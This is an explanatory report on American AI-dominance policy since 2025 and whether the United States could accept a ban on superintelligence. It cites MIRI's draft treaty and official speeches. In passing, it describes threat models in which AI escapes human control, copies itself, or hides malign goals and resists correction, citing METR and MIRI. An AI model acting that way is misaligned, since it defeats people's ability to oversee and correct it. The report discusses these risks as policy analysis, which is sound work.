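# American AI Primacy Since 2025 and the Prospect of Forgoing Superintelligence

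## What would it mean to forgo superintelligence, and what is a primacy doctrine?

Dominance in artificial intelligence (AI) has been a declared aim of United States policy since January 2025. President Donald Trump signed the first AI order of his second term on January 23, 2025, three days after taking office. In December 2025 he signed another, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which begins by linking American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". According to a summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn, *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the order's stated purpose is to "sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance".

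Over the same period, tens of thousands of scientists, public figures and ordinary citizens have asked governments to prohibit superintelligence, one possible product of AI research. Such a ban may conflict with the goal of American primacy. A state that means to stay ahead of every rival might agree to slow down for a while, or to stop as long as others stop. It is less clear whether it could agree to stop permanently, and that depends on what it would give up and on what terms.

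### Superintelligence and the case against building it

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A program that beats every human at chess doesn't qualify, because a superintelligence would have to outdo the best people across fields such as science, persuasion, military planning and the design of further AI. It remains hypothetical, but many leading AI companies aim to build it within the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies.

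That definition is too loose for a treaty, since nobody can tell in advance which system will meet it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) tried to tighten it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that wants AI development halted. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development that breaks its limits on training is an attempt to build superintelligence.

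The case against building superintelligence starts from how developers make AI systems. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numerical weights, rather than developers programming goals line by line, and nobody can tell from those weights how the system will act in situations unlike its training. Scher and colleagues argue that a system far more capable than people and with different aims could permanently disempower humanity, and that extinction would be a plausible result. Loss of control is the usual name for AI acting against human intentions when nobody can correct or stop it any longer. Opinions on the odds vary widely. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Sceptics such as the computer scientist Yann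 LeCun reply that such machines would have no built-in drive to preserve themselves.

Most people who accept this argument want superintelligence delayed until someone has solved the problem. Wanting it *never* built takes a further premise. One possible premise is that no amount of research could make it possible to control something vastly more capable than people. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has voiced a version of this worry, saying he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Another is that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would do unacceptable harm. The Future of Life Institute's concerns include economic obsolescence and the loss of liberty and dignity, which better safety engineering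 would not obviously prevent. Scher and colleagues add that if a private company built an obedient superintelligence under present conditions, between one and ten people might control it. People who want superintelligence never built can still support other kinds of AI. In its press release, the Future of Life Institute looked forward to AI tools that help people flourish.

### Permanent ceilings, pauses and rival-contingent restraint

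Forgoing superintelligence in the full sense means accepting a *permanent ceiling*, a limit on AI capability with no end date and no condition that anyone expects to lift it. A *pause* is a halt or slowdown that ends on a set date or once a stated condition is met, such as a convincing demonstration of safety. *Rival-contingent restraint* is a limit that one state keeps only as long as its rival keeps the same limit, so it ends if the rival cheats or withdraws.

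Real proposals do not always fit under one label. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until there is a broad consensus among scientists that developers will do it "safely and controllably", along with strong support from the public. More than 71,000 people have signed, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The newsletter called the proposal a moratorium, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read it the same way in his headline, *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

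As worded, the Statement proposes a pause. Both of its conditions must be met before the ban can end, but the signatories do not promise that it will end then. Nor do they say who would judge whether a consensus is broad or public support strong. If scientists never agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would last forever, so someone who expects that can sign the Statement as an effectively permanent ceiling. The distinction still matters to a government, because accepting a pause preserves its claim to build superintelligence later and gives it a reason to keep its chips and researchers. The Statement does not mention China or any other state's conduct, so nothing in it is rival-contingent.

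MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is far more detailed. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform, and would monitor runs above 10²². The cap is strict enough to rule out a training run like that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴. But a cap on computing power cannot limit capability by itself, because better methods get more out of each calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is too little to trigger monitoring. Their draft therefore also prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence.

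The draft is a very long pause in the legal form of a permanent treaty. Under Article XV, it "shall be of unlimited duration", but, as the word "Premature" in the title implies, it is meant to last only until AI development is "no longer catastrophically dangerous", potentially for decades. Its drafters suggest that lifting it might be justified by, among other things, a years-long record of success in alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. Amendments need the agreement of every member of an Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, so neither could relax the limits alone.

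Joining plainly depends on what the rival does, since the drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Withdrawal is more complicated. A state may withdraw on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", language borrowed from earlier arms control treaties. Many of those treaties leave a departing state free to build, but the proposed treaty would require it to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips first, and the remaining parties could still sabotage or bomb any project aimed at superintelligence. If China cheated, the intended remedy would be to stop China, and the United States would stay bound.

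An American president might not see it that way. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day weigh the danger of a secret foreign project against the danger of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Even a formally permanent limit can depend in practice on what rivals do. Scher and colleagues note that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had unlimited duration, but the United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations.

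### Primacy, the balance of power and relative gains

The word "primacy" comes from a debate about what the United States should do with its position after the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Why International Primacy Matters* (1993), Samuel Huntington used it to mean that one government can influence more actors, on more issues, than any other government. He thought American primacy was worth keeping even where war between great powers had become unlikely, because states would keep competing for economic power. At the time, he worried mainly about Japan.

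*Competing Visions for U.S. Grand Strategy* (Posen and Ross, 1996) compares primacy with its alternatives. The most relevant alternative here is a *balance of power*, in which no state is strong enough to dominate the rest and each is safe because others can check its rivals. A government content with such a balance can accept an equal, but advocates of primacy, as Posen and Ross describe them, believe that only American preponderance secures the peace, so they see the rise of an equal as a failure in itself. Posen and Ross doubted that primacy could last, because wealth and technology spread and new great powers emerge.

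Under the AI primacy doctrine, which applies this idea to a single technology, the United States must keep a clear lead over every rival. Trump described the goal in almost those terms at the United Nations in September 2026, as reported in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He said that the country was leading China "by a lot and everyone else", and that "we're going to keep it that way". The lead here is the gap between the best American and Chinese models, usually counted in months. A shared ceiling directly threatens that lead, because once the leader stops at an agreed level, the follower can catch up.

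Political scientists call this kind of worry a concern about *relative gains*, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival rather than how much it gains overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint decision to stop short of superintelligence is worth 10 to each country in danger avoided. The United States, being ahead, also gives up an advantage worth 4, while China escapes a disadvantage worth 4, so the United States gains 6 and China gains 14. An American government that considers only its own gain would sign, but one that compares the two may refuse because China gains 8 more, even though the deal would leave the United States better off. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own plan.

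### Three questions for any American measure

Governments can do a good deal about dangerous AI without limiting how capable it becomes. Testing a model before release, for example, may delay it or change who can use it, but the company has already built it and can start on the next. Three questions help to sort such measures, and official statements too:

1. Does it cap capability, or only delay or supervise it?
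2. When does it end?
3. Does it depend on China?

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 combines a cap, a pause and supervision. According to Roll Call, the cap would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, along with systems that show warning signs such as the capacity to deceive people or modify their own functions. Roll Call mentions no end date for the cap, so it would be permanent unless a later Congress repealed it. The bill would also pause development of advanced AI until a new federal department exists and has written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans before development and win approval before public release.

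None of these duties would depend on China's actions, although the new department would have to help seek international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement, which is a demand for rival-contingent restraint.

### "Super Intelligence", the official name for all AI

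It has been harder to say what forgoing superintelligence would mean since September 29, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The White House presented the order together with a voluntary accord with industry, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

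The legal definition has not changed either. In the order, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, meaning a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set. This includes a program that suggests films. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Changing the statutes would need an act of Congress.

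A week before the signing, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the new name was already a term of art. The two uses look different in writing, because specialists write superintelligence as one lower-case word and the administration writes it as two capitalised words, but they sound the same in speech. At the United Nations, a week before he signed the order, Trump moved from "AI" to "SI" to "superintelligence" within a few words and concluded that whoever wins it "wins". He may have meant an industrial and military contest over AI in general, which the United States could in principle win while staying below a ceiling, or a race to build superintelligence in the older sense, which a ceiling would forbid. He said he preferred the new word because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", which favours the first reading but does not settle the matter. His remark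 in December, quoted by Giella, that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that" is no clearer.

Usage elsewhere is mixed. Giella found federal web pages that use both terms, including a State Department page that refers to a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then reverts to "AI". Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term. Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve the new one for models at or near actual superintelligence. Someone using the administration's vocabulary could mistake a proposal to ban superintelligence for a proposal to ban all AI, including film recommendations. People could also mistake a statement about all AI for one about superintelligence specifically. When Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should not create international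 structures that might constrain innovation in "SI", he meant AI as a whole. His words are therefore weak evidence of how the administration would respond to a limit on superintelligence alone.

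## What did the United States reject at the Paris summit, and has it held to that since?

The Trump administration first set out its position on international AI rules in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after taking office. Vice President JD Vance told a summit of government leaders that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and the United States declined to sign the declaration that about 60 countries endorsed. Exactly what it rejected matters for any shared limit on AI, because someone would need to check that every country was keeping to that limit.

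### From safety to "action"

Britain held the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the danger from frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that such models could do catastrophic harm. The agenda had widened by the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. South Korea's president later recalled in a Security Council debate that the Seoul Declaration set out three aims, "safety, innovation, and inclusion".

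France co-hosted the third summit with India and called it the AI Action Summit. India followed with an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) welcomed the progression from safety to action to impact but doubted that the new names were "much more than cosmetic".

The debate was already changing before Vance arrived in Paris. Soon after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, took this as a sign that other governments also saw a need to reframe the debate.

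### Vance's speech

Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, announced near the start that he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity". He made four main points:

1. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner of choice for countries and businesses adopting it.
2. Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
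3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and the administration would not let anyone turn American systems into tools of authoritarian censorship.
4. Policy would favour workers, whom Vance expected AI to make more productive.

He also stated the primacy doctrine, saying that the United States was the leader in AI and that "our administration plans to keep it that way". To protect that advantage, the administration would ensure that companies built the most powerful systems in the United States, on chips designed and made there.

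Vance said that AI "will never replace human beings", and he compared it to the steam engine and Bessemer steel. He was not describing superintelligence, so he was not directly answering people who want to prohibit machines that outdo humans at nearly everything, although some of his reasoning would apply to their proposal.

Vance made two arguments against regulation. The first was that small firms faced endless legal bills under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and that some had blocked European users as a result. The second was that the companies asking most loudly for safety rules are very often those that already dominate the market, so governments should ask whom a rule would benefit. That is a fair question about licences and paperwork, which large firms can absorb more easily than small ones. The argument is weaker against a cap on the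 largest training runs, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, because it would first affect the few companies rich enough to attempt them.

Vance then said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He said the administration would block such efforts and keep adversaries from acquiring AI that could "threaten all of our people", and he warned other governments that partnering with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He named no country, but his examples were subsidised security cameras and 5G equipment, and The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative outlet, took him to mean the Chinese Communist Party. He was warning against buying a rival's infrastructure. An arms control agreement is different, and the United States made several with the Soviet Union without trusting it or depending on its technology.

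Vance closed his speech with a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty and prosperity in the right ones. If governments chose "to hold ourselves back" on AI, he said, they would alter the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. He immediately added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

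Vance's comparison of AI to a sabre implies that AI is dangerous only in the wrong hands. If so, the remedy is to keep the best AI in the right hands, which is the purpose of primacy. The case for a permanent ceiling on AI is that superintelligence would be dangerous in anyone's hands, a claim Vance did not address.

### The declaration that Washington would not sign

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) applied only to non-military uses of AI. Its signatories wanted AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. According to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, their other priorities included avoiding market concentration, shaping the future of work, making AI environmentally sustainable and coordinating international governance. The statement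 also linked this work to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which include targets on poverty, health and climate.

Climate Action counts 61 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories, while HCAMag gives a total of 64, including China. Britain, like the United States, did not sign. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. The United States gave no explanation at the time, so Vance's speech is the best guide to its reasons.

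The declaration was a statement of principles. It did not limit AI capabilities or provide for inspectors, so a government could have signed it and still built superintelligence. China's signature and the United States' refusal are therefore weak evidence of whether either country would accept such a limit.

### Did Washington reject safety, or regulation?

Some of what Vance said in Paris suggests that the administration had rejected safety as a subject. Besides his opening line, he said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Later American statements went further. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, links the American stance on global governance to scepticism that AI poses existential risks at all. If this is right, no redesign of an international agreement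 would satisfy Washington, because the administration sees no danger large enough to require an agreement.

Supporters of the speech interpreted it more narrowly. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised it as a rejection of "European-style, risk-averse" regulation. Much of the transcript supports this reading. Vance named two European laws, complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and did not mention any proposal about loss of control or dangerous capabilities. Britain also showed that a government could turn down the declaration and still work on safety. Seven months later its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, told the Security Council that Britain's AI Security Institute had more dedicated researchers than any other.

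The narrower interpretation fits the speech better. Vance told his audience that "we need international regulatory regimes" that foster AI technology rather than strangle it, although Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, wrote that he had put innovation above regulation "or international accords". In February 2025, the administration objected to what international rules might contain and to their effect on American companies, but not yet to international rules as such.

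### The United Nations, September 2025

That objection came seven months later, in a Security Council debate on AI and international security, when Kratsios said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* gives the rest of the sentence as "and global governance of AI". In the same speech, he listed "so-called existential risk", social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that he said endanger progress.

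Kratsios's remarks support both interpretations of Paris. He dismissed the most extreme risk outright, which Vance had not done. But he also warned that improper use of AI could "erode deterrence" and "create destabilizing effects", which are military safety concerns. And he said the way forward lay partly in "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", so he was rejecting institutions with authority over states, not agreements between them.

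China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, had spoken just before him. Ma backed a central role for the UN in governing AI and said that AI must remain under human control. He also condemned "erecting high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. He proposed shared norms, technical standards and training for developing countries, but no limit on AI capability and no inspections. The two governments' stated positions on the UN were far apart, but neither offered to let outsiders check its most advanced AI work.

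Kratsios's statement rules out one familiar design for a verified ceiling, a world agency with its own power to inspect companies and order them to stop. MIRI's draft treaty gives Washington a veto over amendments, but a coalition of states would still monitor large American training runs, and an administration that objects to "centralized control" could object to that too.

A day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump had proposed international verification for a different technology, biological weapons. He told the General Assembly that the United States would lead enforcement of the global ban on them, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which established the ban, has no inspection system. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* points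 out that the speech appeared to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to one. Trump also called on every nation to end the development of biological weapons "once and for all" (The Washington Times, 2025), and spoke of weapons so powerful that using them might end the world.

The Trench, a blog on biological and chemical disarmament, found little substance in the plan. Fluegel, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought that member states should spend less time analysing the details and more time using the political opening. Even a vague pledge is evidence that the president has no objection in principle to permanently banning a dangerous technology, or to an international system for enforcing the ban.

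It doesn't follow that Trump would accept the same for AI. His proposal uses AI to check other people's biology, while a ceiling on AI would require giving inspectors access to American data centres and records of what the chips there were doing. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, so verification would help it enforce a choice it had already made, but a verified AI ceiling would require it to give up a lead it is still trying to extend.

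### New Delhi, February 2026

Kratsios restated the position in New Delhi, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." This time he did not limit the objection to efforts by international bodies, and he added that the administration had "now said many times" that this was its view. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the rejection of global governance among the main themes of his speech, so it was settled policy.

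Kratsios gave fuller reasons than he had at the UN. He argued that focusing on safety and "speculative risks" entrenches the leading companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He repeated his Security Council warning that heavy regulation could itself become a means of tyranny. He also argued that people need different things from AI, so its governance "must be local". But he said that regulation was necessary to earn the public's trust, and he favoured rules for particular uses and sectors.

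Leaving AI rules to each country is reasonable for most uses of AI. India and the United States may reasonably want different rules for medical software or school tutoring programs. But local rules work poorly when harm crosses borders, and loss of control over a superintelligence would be the extreme case, since a system built in one country could threaten every other. Kratsios avoided this problem by treating such risks as speculative. His conclusion about governance is acceptable if he is right about the risk, but anyone who thinks the risk is real will find local rules inadequate for dealing with it.

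Kratsios said that governments that put their own people first need not join international schemes that are "purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Taken literally, this excludes any verification agency strong enough to be useful, because inspecting American data centres would intrude on American self-determination, and an agency that could not inspect them would be symbolic. Previous administrations accepted some intrusion in nuclear treaties because the other side had to accept it as well, but Kratsios did not discuss that exchange.

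He did mention nuclear energy, but as a warning. He said it had been "abandoned and left unrealized" for decades, and that fear must not do the same to AI. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, had drawn the opposite lesson in the Security Council five months earlier. He recalled that past generations had built new institutions to govern nuclear energy and weapons, and argued that AI needed new mechanisms too.

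The administration was still willing to use international institutions when they served its aims. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced financing to help developing countries buy American AI, including money from a new World Bank fund. The administration also let some joint statements pass. Leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 economies that decides by consensus, adopted a declaration on AI at their 2025 summit in South Korea, according to ICAS (2025), a research institute on US–China relations. At the same summit, President Xi Jinping proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The administration would accept a voluntary text about cooperation, but not a standing body with authority over AI, particularly one conceived in Beijing.

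### Shenzhen, November 2026

Kratsios had repeated the American objection at the Security Council before APEC's leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Trump took up the theme himself there, with Xi as his host.

News reports differ on whether Trump opposed "globalist" or "robust" regulation of AI at the 2026 APEC summit. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) reports that he vowed to block any "globalist regulation". Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) also uses "globalist", as does a longer Turkish report, Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). But IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". The difference matters because "robust"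 would include strict rules at home, whereas "globalist" points to rules from abroad. "Globalist" is more likely because three of the four accounts use it, and it also fits better with the restraints that Washington had accepted at home by then.

Like Vance in Paris, Trump made a concession alongside his refusal. He said AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", and that "we have to be very careful in managing those bad elements", but he did not say who should manage them. By then he was using "SI" to mean all AI, so his opposition to anything that would "control and stifle SI" was not limited to superintelligence. Read literally, it includes opposition to an international ceiling on superintelligence, but nothing in the reports suggests that he was considering such a ceiling separately.

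After the UN meetings of 2025, Axios (2025) warned that the United States might be absent from any global agreement on AI disasters. Trump went further in Shenzhen, saying of international control that "we won't allow that to happen, frankly", which implies stopping other countries as well as declining to take part. The United States can veto any scheme that depends on a binding Security Council resolution. A verified ceiling that needed no such resolution would still not cover the companies with the strongest models if the United States stayed out.

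Since Paris, the American position has hardened from demanding international rules that foster AI to promising to block international control of it. But these statements were all aimed at global bodies, and countries can verify a limit without one. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites without supervision by a UN agency. Nothing Vance, Kratsios or Trump said in these forums rules out a similar arrangement with China, and Trump was due to meet Xi later the same day.

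## What does the AI Action Plan commit the government to?

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, under the heading "Winning the Race", is the fullest account of what Washington intends to do about AI. American officials' speeches abroad mostly explained what it opposes. The plan sets no limit on AI capability and does not instruct anyone to negotiate one. It also doesn't set a goal of building superintelligence, a word that appears nowhere in the text. These omissions could leave room for a limit, or they could amount to a decision not to have one.

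### The order behind the plan

President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI policy, an executive order of October 2023, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Biden order had directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an annotated copy of federal law, lists Trump's order revoking it.

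Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), followed three days later. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy. That policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving it.

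The AI Action Plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies. Hujber, writing for SSTI, a nonprofit that promotes technology-based growth, counted more than 90 of them. Dean Ball, who drafted most of the plan as an adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in an interview with Statecraft, *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, that it replaced Biden's executive order but was "more of a report." According to *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA, a Georgetown-run policy database, the plan applies mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

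The AI Action Plan is less binding than the word "commit" suggests. It cannot require companies to do or stop doing anything, and agencies need legal authority and funding from other sources to carry it out. The plan is better evidence of the administration's goals than of legal requirements.

### Dominance, the space race and the three pillars

The plan opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This is a demanding form of the primacy doctrine, since a country that leads by only a few months still has a challenger. At the launch, Trump promised "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2025, *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*).

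Kratsios, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser, signed the introduction. They argue that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They also compare the contest to the space race. The comparison describes the goal poorly, though it works as a call to effort. Most people think the United States won the space race when it landed on the Moon in 1969, and it did not have to keep winning afterwards. Dominance that a country must "maintain" has no such endpoint. The plan never defines victory, so officials and analysts have argued since about what it would mean.

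The first of the plan's three pillars, faster innovation, begins with the claim that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". The White House budget office would work with agencies to repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. Agencies would also limit AI-related funding to states whose regulations might make the money less effective. The plan also supports research into "new and transformative paradigms" that would make AI more capable, as well as open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

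The second pillar is infrastructure. The government would exempt some data centre projects from detailed environmental review, offer federal land for data centres and the power plants that supply them, and prevent existing power plants from closing too early.

The third pillar, diplomacy and security, calls for selling American AI to allies and denying it to adversaries. The Commerce Department would gather proposals from industry for export packages of American chips, models and software. Trump ordered this the same day in Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which lists "continued technological dominance" among its aims. Officials would also explore using location-verification features on advanced chips to confirm that they are not in "countries of concern", and write new export controls on components of chip-making machines. If allies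 sold China what the United States withheld, Washington could respond with tariffs.

### What the plan does about danger

The plan acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood" and that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Scher and colleagues begin their case against building superintelligence from much the same fact and conclude that developers should stop, whereas the plan proposes research. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), methods of controlling AI systems, and ways to make them harder to trick. The stated purpose is to let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security work where lives are at stake.

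The plan assigns testing mainly to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI would work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as their use in cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The plan also justifies testing on competitive grounds, since America leads and the dangers in its models are therefore "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have.

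The plan sets no consequence for a bad test result. A developer could decline to have a model tested, or release one that had scored alarmingly high on a test of weapons-related capabilities, without breaking any of the plan's rules.

The section on biosecurity is stricter. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and someone could use them to obtain parts of a dangerous pathogen. Any institution that receives federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the government would enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The plan also calls for working with allies to spread such screening internationally. The administration was therefore willing to back a mandatory safety rule, and to promote it abroad, when it could name a specific danger. The rule restricts what people can do with AI's help without limiting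 how capable the AI becomes.

Several safety advocates had expected a worse plan. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* collected their reactions. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the plan "cautiously promising". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute thought parts of it were a step in the right direction, but called it a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control.

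### What the text leaves out

The plan does not contain the terms "superintelligence", "pause", "moratorium", "loss of control", "general intelligence" or "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks). It uses "alignment" in connection with Chinese Communist Party talking points, allied export policy and job training, not alignment research. The word "dangerous" appears once, to describe the Biden administration's actions on AI.

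The government had invited public comments on the plan, and several organisations raised the missing subjects:

- Van Beek (2025), in *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, asked for a moratorium on AI that might escape human control, including systems able to improve or copy themselves, and for a mandatory off-switch on all advanced AI. Van Beek, a former adviser to the Senate Republican leader John Thune, was writing for the Future of Life Institute. He presented uncontrollable AI as a threat to the president's own authority.
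- METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) warned that AI systems could plausibly acquire "unintended and/or malign goals", hide them and resist correction. METR is a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do.
- MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* raised the risk of human extinction and recommended coordinating with China, along with keeping America's technological lead.

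The concern also came from outside the groups that want AI development halted. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that Ball joined after leaving government, told the administration that AGI posed distinct risks and called for "a large dose of humility" about them.

### International bodies and Chinese influence

The plan names the UN, the G7, the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development among the bodies that have proposed AI rules or strategies. It says too many of these proposals have favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct with an unwelcome cultural agenda. It also accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

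Under the plan, the State and Commerce Departments would use America's position in these bodies to "vigorously advocate" for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. This is close to what Vance had said in Paris, and milder than Kratsios's total rejection of centralised control at the Security Council two months later. In July 2025 the administration still sought to shape international AI governance rather than reject it.

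On export controls, the plan recommends agreements among smaller groups of allies rather than relying only on "multilateral treaty bodies." Such a group can keep chips from China, but a shared limit on AI would have to include China. The plan recommends no talks with Beijing about risks that both countries face.

### What the silence means

There is a reasonable case that the plan's silence on superintelligence means little. The plan covers "near-term execution" and objects to smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage", which leaves open a different policy later. Ball also takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that focuses on global risks, he argued that most proposals for governing it are premature and that governments should prefer measures they are unlikely to regret however AI develops. Interpretability research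 is one such measure, because it is useful whether superintelligence arrives in three years or never. A drafter with this view could have left superintelligence out because officials would never have agreed on it and didn't need to agree on it to take useful first steps.

No sentence in the plan makes superintelligence a goal. The United States could have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" with systems well short of superintelligence, as long as everyone else's were less powerful.

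The plan's instructions still apply to superintelligence, even though they don't name it. A superintelligent system would be a more powerful AI system, and agencies are to clear obstacles to such systems, fund breakthroughs and secure the electricity they need. The plan sets no threshold at which agencies should stop. Pethokoukis supports most of the plan and works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, so he has no general objection to rapid growth. But he worried that the plan's failure to address superintelligence left the country vulnerable to machines that could "outthink their creators" and act against their wishes.

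The plan also makes a limit harder to enforce. Biden's reporting requirement was already gone, and the plan discourages states from replacing it. The plan encourages open-weight models, but nobody can recall the copies once a developer releases one, so a later limit could not easily stop people from building on them. It also promotes new data centres, which would give inspectors more sites to monitor.

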